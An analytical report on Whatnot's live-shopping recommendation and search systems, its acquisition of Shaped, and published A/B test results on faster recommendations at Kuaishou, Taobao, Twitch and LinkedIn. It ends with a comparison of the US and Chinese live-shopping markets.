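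Morton's *Whatnot Integrates With Shopify In Bid To Woo Bigger Brands* reports that Whatnot hopes its connection with Shopify will attract larger brands, and that 30 businesses took part in a trial that began in late 2025. RTIH's *Shopify connects with live shopping platform Whatnot* reports that sales through the connection exceeded $10 million during the trial, across nearly 20 categories. That is respectable for 30 businesses, but only a little over 0.1% of Whatnot's live sales in 2025.

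Variants let a seller group the sizes or colors of one product under a single listing. According to Whatnot's *Variants for Sellers*, a listing can have up to 100 variants and 1,000 units in total, but only for fixed-price sales during a live show. A brand could use variants to sell a new jacket in five sizes, but a reseller couldn't use them to auction 100 different secondhand jackets.

Listing templates should help that reseller more. The seller sets up a group of products in advance, such as denim jackets, then uses buttons to pick the brand, size, condition and color while each item is on screen. If that takes five seconds per jacket, 100 jackets take about eight minutes instead of 100 minutes. The details can appear on screen during the auction and carry over to the buyer's receipt and the packing slip, and Whatnot could use them to learn what the buyer likes. But the seller enters them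 after the auction has started, which is too late for anyone to find that jacket through a search.

A seller who wants buyers to find a jacket before the show has to list it in advance, and AI can make that faster. Retail Brew's *‘Whatnot looks like all of e-commerce’* (2025) reported in November that sellers could create listings with a phone camera. Whatnot's instructions describe a similar feature, Snap Listing, as a limited trial. The seller takes up to eight photographs and chooses a category, and the software fills in the title, description, shipping profile and other details for the seller to check. The seller still has to photograph each item, which may be worth the trouble for a $60 jacket but not for a $5 shirt.

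## How did Whatnot choose which shows to display before the purchase, and what could Shaped add?

Whatnot had already rebuilt its recommendation system once when it bought Shaped. In a statement that AlleyWatch published, Fuentes traced the work from "the earliest collaborative filters" to models that make predictions while the user waits. A collaborative filter bases its recommendations on the behavior of people with similar histories. If many Funko Pop buyers also follow a certain comic-book seller, the filter recommends that seller to other Funko Pop buyers.

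The most detailed public account of the rebuilding comes from Chalk, which sells Whatnot part of the new system and so has a reason to make the old one look bad. Chalk didn't date the account, but gives Whatnot's live sales for the previous year as over $3 billion. That fits 2024, so Chalk probably wrote it in 2025.

### Ten billion predictions a night

For much of its growth, Whatnot used batch prediction, which means computing scores in advance and storing them. Every night it computed more than 10 billion scores, each for one user and one show, so they were ready when buyers opened the app the next day.

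Two million users and 5,000 shows, for example, would make 10 billion pairs. Doubling both would make 40 billion, so the nightly job grew much faster than Whatnot did. By the end, only about 90% of users were getting personalized recommendations. Chalk does not explain what the other 10% saw, though a list of popular shows is the usual substitute.

Most of the scores went to waste, because most users either didn't open the app that day or didn't scroll past the first few shows. Chalk says that Whatnot computed trillions of scores it never used, which is plausible, since 10 billion a night comes to 3.65 trillion a year. In *AI thumbnails get fewer clicks. Show buyers the real thing*, published on 18 November 2026, Whatnot reported that buyers had seen more than 38 billion show thumbnails so far that year, or nearly 120 million a day. Even at that level of traffic, presumably far higher than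 when Whatnot computed scores in batches, 10 billion scores a night would be about 85 for every thumbnail seen.

The wasted computing cost money, but the delay did more harm to buyers and sellers. A new seller waited about 24 hours to appear in personalized feeds. The system also did not use anything a buyer had done since the last nightly run. If a Pokémon collector spent Saturday afternoon watching denim shows, her home feed would still be full of Pokémon that evening.

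Nightly predictions were normal for an American company when Whatnot was starting out. In *Real-time Machine Learning For Recommendations*, Yan noted that many Chinese companies had adopted real-time machine learning while US companies were still assessing its value.

### What happens when a buyer opens the app

The newer system uses online inference, which means computing the scores when the user opens the app. Chalk describes the path of one request:

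1. The buyer opens the app, and her phone sends a request to Whatnot's servers.
2. The servers fetch the list of live and upcoming shows.
3. Chalk's software computes the features for each pairing of this buyer with a show, using both stored history and recent activity.
4. A model scores the shows.
5. The ranked feed reaches the buyer in about 150 milliseconds.

A request can involve tens of thousands of features and more than a megabyte of data. If a request covers 3,000 shows and uses 30,000 features, the model has about 10 pieces of information per show.

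Whatnot partly explains to sellers how it chooses shows in *Understand how discoverability works on Whatnot*. For the main "For You" feed, the system first picks eligible shows using the buyer's past activity, such as shows she has bookmarked and categories she follows. It then ranks them by how likely she is to engage. The most important actions it predicts are views, bids and orders, but Whatnot hasn't published how much weight each one gets.

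The most important signals are facts about the seller, such as their main category and average order value, and the buyer's history with that seller and category. Whatnot also considers how well sellers treat customers, including how quickly they ship and how often they cancel orders or give refunds.

Most of these signals describe what a seller usually does. They would help the system find a reliable clothing seller for a buyer who likes clothes, but the system couldn't tell from them that the seller is offering only denim tonight. Whatnot may be using more specific signals than the ones it lists for sellers, given that Verrilli warned in Modern Retail about relying on yesterday's sales.

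Some feeds involve much less prediction. According to Whatnot's guide, the feed of followed sellers and the category feeds rank shows by how active each seller's channel has been recently. Two buyers who open the vintage clothing category would presumably see the same shows in the same order, with established sellers at the top. This seems to conflict with Chalk's statement that all of Whatnot's feed recommendations use online inference. The guide is undated and may be older than that statement, or Chalk may be counting only personalized feeds.

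### What became faster

Chalk gives these figures for the change:

| Measure | Nightly system | Online system |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start delay | About 24 hours | Under 1 hour |
| "Prediction latency" | About 24 hours | About 150 milliseconds |
| Users who get a personalized feed | About 90% | 99.9% |
| Time to develop and try a change | Weeks | Days |

The second row compares the age of the old system's predictions with the response time of the new system, so it doesn't show that the system became more than 500,000 times faster. The old system could probably also return its stored scores in milliseconds, but those scores were out of date.

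The online system still gives weight to older actions. Chalk says that the system's features include "1-hour lookbacks", which cover the past hour, and that Whatnot is moving toward one-minute ones. Suppose a buyer places six bids on sneakers between 8:00 and 8:40, loses them all, and then bids twice on denim at 8:54. At 8:55, a feature that covers the last hour still counts six bids on sneakers and two on denim, while one that covers the last minute or two counts only the denim bids. The shorter period is noisier, though, because two bids are weak evidence of what the buyer wants.

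Whatnot appears to have shortened the delay further after Chalk wrote its account. By July 2026 it was down to minutes, and Verrilli told Modern Retail that Whatnot could "update features in a model at the minute level". A Whatnot seller who built the listing app Shelf Snap provides some second-hand support. The seller took a post by Whatnot's engineers to mean that records of watching, bidding and buying now update almost instantly instead of once a day.

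Shaped wasn't responsible for cutting the delay from a day to minutes. Whatnot had already replaced its nightly system when Chalk described the new one, and Verrilli gave the interview about a week after the companies announced the deal. A new team could hardly have rebuilt the feed of a company that size in a week.

Updating the features also doesn't update the model. Huyen (2020) describes two levels of real-time machine learning. At the first, a system makes predictions in real time. At the second, it also updates the model with new data in real time. Everything Whatnot and Chalk have published concerns the first level.

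If old cameras suddenly became fashionable among card collectors, the model would keep underestimating most collectors' interest in them until Whatnot retrained it. Whatnot doesn't appear to have said how often it does that. Chalk's figures, which fall from weeks to days, are for how long engineers take to develop a new version of the model, not how often the existing one is retrained.

Retraining also needs accurate records of the data the model had when it made each prediction. Suppose a buyer has placed two bids in the past hour when she opens her feed at 8:00, then places five more and wins a jacket at 8:14. If the training data lists seven bids at 8:00, the model will learn from information it would not have in real use, and its test results will overstate how well it works. Chalk's software can save the features as they stood at 8:00. It also defines each feature, such as "bids in the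 last hour", the same way in training and in the live feed.

Chalk's figures are good evidence that the system became more current and reached more people. Chalk also credits the change with improving Whatnot's "commercial performance", but the table has no data on purchases, conversion or time spent watching, so it provides little evidence about whether the system increased sales.

### How Whatamix puts a feed together

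Companies often build each feed separately, even though most feeds need the same steps. Whatnot tried to avoid this duplication with a system called Whatamix. Its engineer Jared Casale described the system in *Whatamix* (2024), a summary of a talk for a machine-learning workshop. The system then ran five of Whatnot's main recommendation feeds, including those for live shows and products.

In Whatamix, engineers describe a feed as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one step to another means that the second needs the first one's output. "Acyclic" means that the arrows never lead back to an earlier step, so the process always finishes.

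The software uses the graph to determine which steps can run at the same time. Suppose fetching the live shows takes 20 milliseconds, fetching the buyer's history takes 30, computing features takes 40, scoring takes 35 and arranging the feed takes 5. Run one after another, these steps take 130 milliseconds. But fetching the shows doesn't depend on the buyer's history, so the software can fetch both at once and finish in 110. Fetching the shows faster would then save no time, because the next step would still have to wait for the history.

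Each step works on "feed entities", which can be shows, products or something else, so a step that runs a model on a list of shows can do the same for a list of jackets. A feed can also contain a smaller feed, such as a row of products that the buyer scrolls sideways. Whatamix builds that row with a separate small graph, then treats it as a single item in the larger feed.

Before building the graph, Whatamix determines which settings apply to the user, including her location and any experiment she is part of. Engineers can then test a new ranking model without writing a separate version of the whole feed. Whatamix also attaches an identifier to each ranking request and to the events that follow. If a buyer opens her feed at 8:00 and wins a jacket at 8:14, Whatnot can trace the purchase back to the ranking that led her to the show.

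According to Casale, a step that is too general needs so many settings that it becomes hard to use, while one that is too specific works in only one feed. Whatnot's engineers therefore try to design steps that are clearly useful in two or three places.

Slow steps are another problem. If the model takes too long to respond, the software can keep waiting, which delays the feed and ties up computers, or use a fallback. For an optional step, the fallback can be a default value. Leaving out a row of products would do little harm. But if the software couldn't fetch a buyer's recent bids and used zero instead, the model would treat a keen bidder as someone who had lost interest, and her feed would get worse without an error message. Casale says Whatnot leaves these choices to the teams responsible for each feed.

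### Correcting searches with GPT

Whatnot used a language model in its search system as early as 2023. ZenML's *Enhancing E-commerce Search with GPT-based Query Expansion* summarizes a post by Whatnot's engineers, who had found that someone who typed "jewlery" got a nearly empty page and could easily think Whatnot had no jewelry. Abbreviations such as "lv" for Louis Vuitton caused similar problems.

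The engineers wanted search to respond in under 250 milliseconds, and asking GPT about each search would have taken too long, so they had GPT do the work in advance. The system collected past searches, put them in a standard form and split them into words. It sent GPT any word that had appeared at least three times in 14 days, and GPT returned suggested corrections or expansions with a confidence level for each. GPT also recognized odd brand names, such as MSCHF, that an ordinary spelling checker might have mistaken for misspellings.

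The system stored the answers. When the next person typed "jewlery", it looked up the word and also searched for "jewelry", weighting the extra results by GPT's confidence. A new misspelling had to wait until the next batch, but this delay mattered much less than the one in the home feed, because correct spellings rarely change, while an item in a live show can sell out in 30 seconds.

Whatnot reported that the new method cut irrelevant results by more than half for searches with misspellings or abbreviations. That figure covers only some searches and doesn't measure the effect on purchases. The method also worked only on single words and in one direction. A search for "sdcc" found items labeled "san diego comic con", but a search for the full name missed items labeled "sdcc".

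Better spelling won't help a buyer find a jacket listed as "1–2 kilos #37" either. The engineers planned to use models to extract brands and sizes from descriptions and recognize products in pictures and video. They also wanted a search for "star wars little green alien" to find Yoda. It is unclear how much of this they finished. Language models have become far more capable since 2023, and Morton says Whatnot handles about 900,000 searches a day, so the search system may now work quite differently.

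### Where Shaped overlaps with Whatnot's system

Whatnot already had a version of most of the components Shaped sold. The last column of this table is inference, because neither company has published a plan for combining the systems.

| Part | Whatnot before the deal | Shaped | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in new data | Features updated by the minute | New events within 30 seconds | Small |
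| Retrieval | Shows picked using past activity | Several methods, including embeddings | Larger for products than for shows |
| Ranking | Scores computed on request | Includes models that learn from the order of actions | Moderate, if Whatnot lacked such models |
| Building feeds | Whatamix | ShapedQL | Small |
| Retraining | Frequency not public | Continuous training | Unclear |
| Testing | Experiments built into Whatamix | Shadow tests, then small live trials | Moderate |
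| Staff | In-house engineers | Nearly a dozen engineers and researchers | Probably the largest |

Whatnot had also been hiring people to improve several of these parts. *Software Engineer, Search and Discovery Platform*, a job advertisement from before the deal, covers retrieval, ranking, live data processing and software that interprets content. By December 2025, Whatnot was looking for an engineer to build data pipelines with delays of under a second. If that delay refers to how long new events take to arrive, Whatnot was already aiming for a much shorter delay than Shaped's 30 seconds. However, a job advertisement shows only what a company wants to build, and some of this work may have gone slowly.

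Shaped's faster response time probably wasn't why Whatnot bought it, since the two companies' figures measure different things. Whatnot's 150 milliseconds covers everything from opening the app to receiving the feed, including computing fresh features for every show. Shaped's 50 milliseconds depends partly on looking up stored predictions. If Whatnot used Shaped's software to compute everything on request, much of the difference might disappear.

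### What Shaped's models could add

Session-based models are a more promising addition. They use what a person has done since opening the app, often including the order of those actions. Y Combinator (2026) lists searching by "session context" among the things Shaped's product could do.

Suppose two buyers each watched three denim shows and three sneaker shows in the past hour, but one watched all the denim shows first and the other watched all the sneaker shows first. A model that receives only the hour's totals can't distinguish between them, while a model that receives the actions in order can predict that the buyer who started with denim now wants sneakers. Whatnot could get part of this benefit from the shorter lookbacks it was already planning, and its engineers may have had models that used the order of actions but never described them in public.

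Better retrieval may help Whatnot more with products than with shows. About 3,000 shows are live at an average moment, and Chalk says that the ranking model scores thousands of shows in each session. Whatnot may therefore be able to score nearly every live show, in which case better retrieval would add little. But if each of those shows had 100 items, there would be 300,000 products to consider, too many for a model to evaluate closely in a fraction of a second.

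Shaped recommends combining several retrieval methods "to cast a wide net". For Whatnot, one method might find items similar to those a buyer has bid on, while another finds shows that similar buyers are watching. This could help a card collector who has never followed a fashion category but would buy a denim jacket. If Whatnot chooses eligible shows mainly from bookmarks and followed categories, as its guide for sellers suggests, a show selling that jacket might never reach the ranking model. Embeddings would help less with a listing called "item as shown", unless Whatnot also made them from photographs or video.

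### Harder problems for the new research team

In Shaped's announcement, Murrell also wrote that companies must rethink evaluation and exploration for live marketplaces. Rethinking evaluation matters because an ordinary A/B test can produce badly wrong results when buyers compete for the same goods.

Imagine that 100 secondhand jackets will sell tonight whatever the feed does. With the old feed, two equal groups of buyers would get 50 each. Whatnot gives one group a new feed that takes them to the auctions sooner, and they win 60 jackets while the other group wins 40. In this test, the new feed appears to increase purchases by 50%, but Whatnot has still sold only 100 jackets and would sell 100 again if everyone got the new feed. Extra competition among buyers might raise prices slightly, but not nearly enough to increase sales revenue by 50%.

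Shaped's usual hour of testing can show whether a new model breaks something or puts people off clicking, but it wouldn't catch this problem or show whether sellers will still be on the platform in six months. Whatnot would need to run some tests across whole categories or regions, so that buyers in different groups rarely bid against each other, and follow the results for much longer.

Whatnot's engineers had already worked on exploration before the deal. The company had advertised for a *Software Engineer, Discovery (Feed)* to build exploration systems that would help small sellers and new categories grow. Murrell's group might do this better, or it might just have more time for it. Engineers who have to keep a fast-growing app running can easily put off a research project for months, and nearly a dozen extra people could make a real difference even if they brought no software.

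### What Whatnot has published since the deal

Whatnot has said little about its recommendation system since July. In the Modern Retail interview, Verrilli promised to keep investing in discovery and to "route" buyers "to the right shows", but gave no details of how Shaped would help. The company doesn't appear to have announced a new recommendation model or published any test results from Murrell's group.

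The closest source is the November post on thumbnails, the pictures that represent shows in the feed. Whatnot studied 2.4 million shows by nearly 200,000 US sellers to find out which pictures attracted people who didn't already follow the seller. It compared shows by the same seller in the same category and adjusted for factors such as timing and position in the feed.

Pictures of a wall of real stock got 4.8% more taps from new viewers, and pictures with more than 20 words of text got 5.6% fewer. For smaller sellers, the figures were about 13% more and 8% fewer. Shows with pictures of real stock also had roughly 3–6% more sales to new shoppers over the following 30 days.

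Comparing each seller with themselves is sensible because it prevents a popular seller with good photographs from distorting the result. But Whatnot goes too far when it says that the extra taps "turned into sales". A seller who has just received a large delivery is more likely to photograph full shelves, and would probably sell more that month whatever picture they used. The result for taps is more convincing because the picture is one of the few things a new viewer sees before tapping.

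The post doesn't mention Shaped. Whatnot says it is working on advising sellers on thumbnails while they set up a show. That could help buyers see what each show is selling, even if the order of shows in the feed stayed the same.

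## How much have faster recommendations helped other live-video services?

Whatnot hasn't published a test of how its faster recommendations affected sales, so the best evidence comes from larger services. Kuaishou, Alibaba's Taobao Live and Twitch have tested new recommendation methods on real viewers. In these tests, clicks rose by up to 14% and watch time by up to 4%, but the value of goods sold rose by less than 1% whenever a company measured it. These gains are probably better than average, because companies seldom publish failed tests.

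### From an hour to five minutes

Kuaishou trains its recommendation model continuously. After showing someone a live stream, the app waits a set time for them to act, turns the record of what they did into a training example and adjusts the model. *Ensure Timeliness and Accuracy* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how Kuaishou cut this wait from an hour to five minutes, and then to 30 seconds.

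Whatnot's delay of minutes applies to its features, the inputs to its recommendation model, whereas Kuaishou sped up the training of its model. If a streamer switches to a more popular game, fresh features can add the audience's growth to the model's inputs, while training on recent data changes how that growth affects its recommendations.

Kuaishou compared the five-minute version with the one-hour version in a four-day A/B test on two pages of its app. The click-through rate, the share of people shown a stream who open it, rose by 13.7% on one page and 9.5% on the other. New follows rose by about 6% on both. Liang and colleagues don't report the number of users in the test or any purchase figures, and four days is too short to tell whether the gains lasted.

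### When a missing purchase is not a refusal

A shorter wait also puts more errors into the training data. In the earlier example, a buyer opened a denim show at 8:00 and won a jacket at 8:14. A system that waits five minutes would record a refusal at 8:05, an error engineers call a "fake negative".

*Moment&Cross* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much Kuaishou missed this way. After five minutes, the system had recorded 96% of the clicks it would record within an hour, but only 79% of the likes and 68% of the gifts, which are virtual presents that viewers pay for. The gifts recorded by then made up 34% of the total gift value. The most expensive gifts tend to come late, so a model trained only on the first five minutes would undervalue the streams where people spend the most.

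Kuaishou's earlier solution trained on each visit twice. It used the data available after five minutes, then sent a correction after an hour if the viewer had done anything more.

The correction works by reversing part of the earlier training. Suppose the model gives the buyer a probability p of making a purchase. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, or "loss". The loss is −log(p) if she buys and −log(1 − p) if she doesn't, so a confident prediction that turns out wrong costs a lot. At 8:05 the system wrongly applies −log(1 − p), which pushes its estimate down. At 9:00 it knows about the jacket and applies

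−log(p) + log(1 − p)

The first term is the normal loss for a purchase, and the second cancels the mistaken loss from 8:05. Adding the two reports leaves −log(p), the same loss as if the purchase had been recorded from the start. The cancellation is only approximate, because the model has changed between the two reports. The feed has also been using a model that learned from a false refusal for 55 minutes.

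The 30-second system avoids most of this by reporting a purchase within 30 seconds but waiting until the viewer leaves the stream to record a refusal. The buyer's 8:14 purchase therefore reaches the model almost at once. If she had left at 8:20 without buying, the system would have recorded a refusal then. It also counts only a viewer's first action of each kind, so ten comments count as one.

### From five minutes to 30 seconds

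Liang and colleagues tested the 30-second version against the five-minute one, again for four days. The click-through rate rose by another 8.3% and 6.8% on the two pages, and new follows by 3.7% and 2.8%.

Faster training may not account for all of the improvement, because the test measured it together with another change. Kuaishou mixes live streams into a feed of short videos, so several minutes can pass between the app choosing a stream and the viewer scrolling down to it. The new version also rechecked its choice every 30 seconds until the viewer got there, and replaced the stream if a better one had come up.

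Cao and colleagues report smaller gains in clicks from 30-second training. Clicks rose by 1.6% on Kuaishou's main app and 0.6% on Kuaishou Lite, while watch time rose by 4.1% and 1.9%. The old version in this comparison already corrected its fake negatives after an hour, which may have left less room for improvement.

The number of gifts fell slightly, by 0.55% on the main app and 1.2% on Lite. Cao and colleagues attribute this to normal variation in an unstable measure. That is plausible, but there is still no evidence here that faster training led viewers to spend more.

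Kuaishou raised spending more by giving its live-stream model more information about viewers' interests than by giving it their latest actions sooner. Short videos make up about 90% of what people see in Kuaishou's main feed, and Cao and colleagues added each viewer's history with these videos to the model. Someone who had watched fishing videos might now get a live stream from a fishing trip. The number of gifts rose by 6.9% on the main app and 8.9% on Lite, and by 24.8% among Lite users who seldom gave gifts.

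### Feedback that takes days

Waiting for a viewer to leave doesn't help if she buys a jacket three days after seeing it. To learn from that purchase, the system needs the features as they were when she first saw the jacket, and keeping those for every item that every user sees would take far too much memory.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a solution from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The system keeps recent features in memory and moves older ones to disk. When a purchase arrives, the software looks for the matching features in memory, then on disk, and combines them with the purchase into a training example. Every few minutes, the training computers send the live model only the parts that have changed, because a whole model can take up several terabytes.

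Twitter researchers had already measured the damage from fake negatives in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019). When they lengthened the wait before training from one hour to nine, the model's accuracy score rose from 8.0 to 11.2. Training without any wait, but with a loss designed to allow for fake negatives, scored slightly higher, at 11.5, and let the model stay up to date.

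Twitch trains separate models for quick and slow actions. Gu and colleagues use immediate results to predict whether someone will start watching a channel, and 14 days of results to predict chats, follows and spending. The 14-day wait gave them about 12 times as many examples of people chatting. When they tried a single model for everything, its rankings for longer viewing got more than 4% worse, because short views are so common that the model learned too little from the rarer actions.

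The gains on Twitch's live service were tiny. In a 14-day A/B test that reached millions of visitors, the number of daily viewers rose by 0.09%. On a service with 10 million daily viewers, that would be 9,000 more people a day. Revenue per person rose by 0.56% among Twitch's most regular viewers and by 0.34% across all viewers, but the second increase was small enough to be chance. In two further 14-day tests of later versions, the gains in viewing were similarly small and there was no clear change in revenue.

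Zhang and colleagues have a newer way to use incomplete results when forecasting three-day watch time. Suppose a viewer has watched for 20 minutes after one day, and a helper model estimates another 25 minutes over the next two. The system trains a temporary copy of the main model on the estimated total of 45 minutes, uses the copy for a day and then deletes it. The main model learns only from complete three-day totals, so errors in the estimates can't build up. The method improved predictions on two sets of real viewing data, but Zhang and colleagues haven't reported a test on a live service.

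### Predicting what a show will sell next

Even a perfectly up-to-date system has data only on what a host has already sold. Lu and colleagues tried to predict the next product on Kuaishou's shopping streams.

Their software lists the products sold so far in a stream, along with a broad, a narrower and a very specific category for each. During training, it hides the last product and learns to predict its very specific category from the earlier products. There are about 5,000 of these categories. During a live stream, the software estimates how likely each category is to come next and passes these probabilities to the ranking model. If jackets have a 40% chance, the ranking model can move the stream up for a jacket buyer before the host shows a jacket. Lu and colleagues predict categories because predicting exact products would take too much computing.

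The software predicted the next category correctly 29.3% of the time, only about five percentage points better than assuming that the host would stay in the same category, which was right 24.1% of the time. It could still help when its first guess was wrong, because the ranking model also receives information about the other likely categories.

Lu and colleagues also predict how the audience will behave. Every 30 seconds, their software counts events such as new viewers, comments and orders, and forecasts the next three counts, covering the next 90 seconds. Forecasts further ahead were less accurate, and by the fourth count they no longer improved predictions of clicks.

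Kuaishou tested the two forecasts separately on shopping streams. The audience forecast raised the value of goods sold by 0.86% and orders by 1.07%. The product forecast raised them by 0.64% and 0.77%. Lu and colleagues don't state how long the tests ran or how many people took part, but Kuaishou has used the system since July 2024.

The product forecast needs a list of what the host has sold. In a later paper on foresight, Cao and colleagues use the stream's content instead. Their software divides the stream into segments, gives similar segments similar codes and predicts which codes will come next. This approach might suit a Whatnot seller whose listings all say "item as shown".

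### New models at Taobao and LinkedIn

Taobao Live has tested a model that represents both a streamer's usual style and what is happening in the current show. *SSRLive* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes giving each show a fairly stable code based on the streamer's recent broadcasts and a second code that changes with the current content and audience. As one streamer's five-minute view count rose from 92 to 509 to 773, the second code changed while the first stayed the same.

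In an A/B test, the new model raised watch time by 3.4%, orders by 2.4% and the value of goods sold by 0.7% compared with Taobao's existing model. The average order was therefore worth about 1.6% less, so the new model seems to have encouraged mostly cheap purchases.

The new model is also more than ten times larger than the old one, so fresher information can't explain all of the improvement. When Shi and colleagues removed the changing code and tested the model on stored data, its predictions of orders got worse, and on one of two accuracy measures they were less accurate than the old model's. The changing code therefore probably contributed a good part of the gain in orders.

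LinkedIn isn't a live-video service, but it gives an idea of how much a mature service can gain from a better model. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses up to 1,000 posts from a member's history, in order, and what the member did with each one. Compared with LinkedIn's previous model, it raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. The model in this test didn't yet receive daily updates, so the gain didn't come from more frequent training. LinkedIn, which has 1.2 billion members and had already worked on its feed for years, considered the gain large enough to move most of its traffic to the new model.

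LinkedIn's model still needed separate data on each post's popularity, because one member's history doesn't show how everyone else is reacting. If Shaped's team builds a similar model for Whatnot, that model will also need live data on other people's bids.

### Clicks, watch time, gifts and purchases

The table gives the gains from each test. A range covers two apps or two pages, and a dash means the researchers didn't report a comparable figure.

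| Test | Change | Clicks or views | Watch time | Gifts or viewer spending | Goods sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, Liang and colleagues | Training delay from 1 hour to 5 minutes | +9.5% to +13.7% | – | – | – |
| Kuaishou, Liang and colleagues | 5 minutes to 30 seconds, plus rechecking | +6.8% to +8.3% | – | – | – |
| Kuaishou, Cao and colleagues | 30-second training | +0.6% to +1.6% | +1.9% to +4.1% | −1.2% to −0.6% | – |
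| Kuaishou, Lu and colleagues | Audience forecast | +0.3% | +0.7% | – | Value +0.9%, orders +1.1% |
| Kuaishou, Lu and colleagues | Product forecast | +0.1% | +0.6% | – | Value +0.6%, orders +0.8% |
| Taobao, Shi and colleagues | Codes that follow the show, larger model | +1.9% | +3.4% | – | Value +0.7%, orders +2.4% |
| Twitch, Gu and colleagues | Separate models for quick and slow actions | – | – | +0.3%, possibly chance | – |
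| LinkedIn, Hertel and colleagues | Model that reads actions in order | – | +2.1% | – | – |

The largest gains are in clicks, which a feed can influence most directly. A purchase also depends on the product, the price and the host. The tests with the largest gains in clicks didn't measure purchases, so we don't know whether a 14% rise in clicks would bring 14% more sales.

A gain of 0.7% would still be worth having, because it would come to $56 million on Whatnot's $8 billion of live sales in 2025. Most of that would go to sellers, and Whatnot would get about $4.5 million from an 8% commission.

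None of these tests measured the benefit of a shorter response time, so they can't be used to estimate the value of Shaped's 50 milliseconds. Taobao's new model took 1.3% longer to respond than the old one, and people still watched and bought more. The results support using fresher information and better models.

### What carries over to Whatnot

Kuaishou's experience with continuous training is probably the most useful part for Whatnot. If Whatnot retrains its models only once a day, it could see a gain like the one Kuaishou got from cutting its delay, but if it already trains continuously, it has much less to gain. Cutting the delay from an hour to five minutes helped Kuaishou more than cutting it from five minutes to 30 seconds, even though the later step included a second improvement.

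Whatnot couldn't copy Kuaishou's training method exactly, because auctions produce another kind of false refusal. If ten people bid on a jacket and one wins, a system that learned only from purchases would record the other nine as refusals, although they wanted the jacket too. Whatnot's model also predicts bids, which should help a good deal. It could go further by treating someone who bid $48 on a jacket that sold for $50 as almost a buyer.

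Leaving a show doesn't always mean rejecting it on Whatnot either. A buyer can place a pre-bid on a jacket, close the app and still win the auction. The system would need to wait until the auction ended before recording a result, or correct the result afterward.

Predicting audience behavior may be harder on Whatnot because its shows attract smaller audiences. *OneLive* (2026) describes Kuaishou training data from 400 million users and 3 million hosts, while Whatnot's study of thumbnails covered nearly 200,000 US sellers. If 400 people normally enter a stream every 30 seconds, chance will usually move the count by about 20, or 5%. If only four normally enter, chance will usually move it by about two, or 50%. The system would therefore need several minutes of data from a small show to distinguish a real rise in interest from chance, and by then the rise might be over.

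Orders are also a poor sign of a sudden rise in interest when a seller auctions one item at a time. A Kuaishou host can release hundreds of identical coats after a countdown, so orders can rise with the audience. A 30-second auction for a single jacket produces at most one order, however many people are watching. The number of bidders and the final price would give Whatnot a better idea of demand.

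For the same reason, Whatnot may not see the full sales gains that Kuaishou and Taobao did. It could gain more by finding bidders for items that would otherwise go unsold or sell for very little.

One-off items are less of a problem for predicting what a seller will show next, because Lu and colleagues predict categories, and the same jacket doesn't have to appear twice. But their method needs a record that the earlier items were jackets, which generic listings don't provide. When a seller has listed the items properly before the show, Whatnot can read the list and hardly needs a forecast. Forecasting would be most useful for sellers who decide what to show as they go, as long as the software can recognize the items from the video.

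Whatnot may also struggle to detect gains as small as these. If 2% of people buy something during a test, reliably detecting a 1% relative improvement, from 2.00% to 2.02%, takes about 7.8 million people per group by the usual rule of thumb. If the test runs long enough for 20% to buy, it takes about 640,000 per group. Twitch needs fewer people because it adjusts for how viewers behaved before the test, and Whatnot could do the same. Even so, a test of one category might miss an improvement worth millions of dollars across the whole marketplace.

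## Has poor discovery kept live shopping small in the United States?

PYMNTS argues that poor discovery, rather than content, has held back live shopping in the United States. In its account, thousands of shows run at once, stock changes by the minute, and auctions end in seconds. A shopper who joins late misses the item she would have bought, and older recommendation systems can't send her to the right show in time.

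PYMNTS describes Whatnot's difficulty with discovery well, but Chinese apps such as Kuaishou have the same difficulty on a larger scale. It can explain why live shopping is smaller in the United States than in China only if Chinese apps handle it better or it does more damage in the United States. The article doesn't show either. It gives two figures from NielsenIQ's *The Commerce Revolution*, a report on retail in Asia and the West, but they aren't about recommendations.

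### What NielsenIQ's figures cover

The first figure is that live shopping in China generated roughly $900 billion in 2025. PYMNTS presents this as NielsenIQ's own estimate, but a note in the Chinese version of NielsenIQ's press release lists it among market estimates that the company cited but did not measure. The Taiwanese press-release service 中央社訊息平台 carried that version as *中國約9,000億美元的直播電商市場規模現已逼近美國電子商務市場規模*.

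The report also puts China's social commerce, or shopping through social media, at only about $500 billion. Yet NielsenIQ says live sales often happen on social apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. For both figures to be right, at least $400 billion of live sales would have to happen elsewhere, on shopping apps such as Taobao. That is possible, but more likely the two estimates come from different sources with different definitions.

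A second estimate is fairly close to the first. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Live-Stream Commerce Surpasses 6 Trillion Yuan* (2026) puts Chinese live sales at over 6 trillion yuan, or $826 billion, citing a report by Meione, a company that manages live-shopping hosts, and an arm of the state news agency Xinhua. Totals like these usually count orders, so they may include goods that buyers later send back. The US Census Bureau's official total for US online retail in 2024 was about $1.2 trillion, so $900 billion is about three-quarters of it, which is not quite "nearly the size."

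The second figure is that 68% of North American consumers have never bought anything through social media. NielsenIQ asked people whether they had ever bought a product "directly through a social media platform". Someone who buys cards on Whatnot every week could truthfully answer no, because Whatnot is a marketplace. Someone who bought a lipstick from a recorded TikTok video would answer yes, even if they had never watched a live sale. The question also didn't cover why people hadn't bought. They may have looked and found nothing they liked, or never looked at all.

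### Fewer buyers, who each spend less

*FAQ on livestream commerce*, by the research company EMARKETER, forecasts that US live sales will reach $19.76 billion in 2026, up 35% from the year before. EMARKETER defines a live buyer as anyone aged 14 or older who buys something during a live session at least once in the year. Its examples of where people can do this include QVC, TikTok and Whatnot.

The table compares these figures with China's. Sales per person is simply total sales divided by the number of people, and the Chinese figure is probably too low because some of the 660 million users may watch without buying.

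| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Live sales | $826 billion to $900 billion | $19.8 billion (2026 forecast) |
| Share of online retail | About one-third | 1.5% |
| People | 660 million users | 58 million buyers |
| Sales per person | About $1,250 | About $340 |
| Live shoppers who take part at least monthly | 87% | 43% |

The last row comes from NielsenIQ and seems to date from 2023, so Americans may take part more often now.

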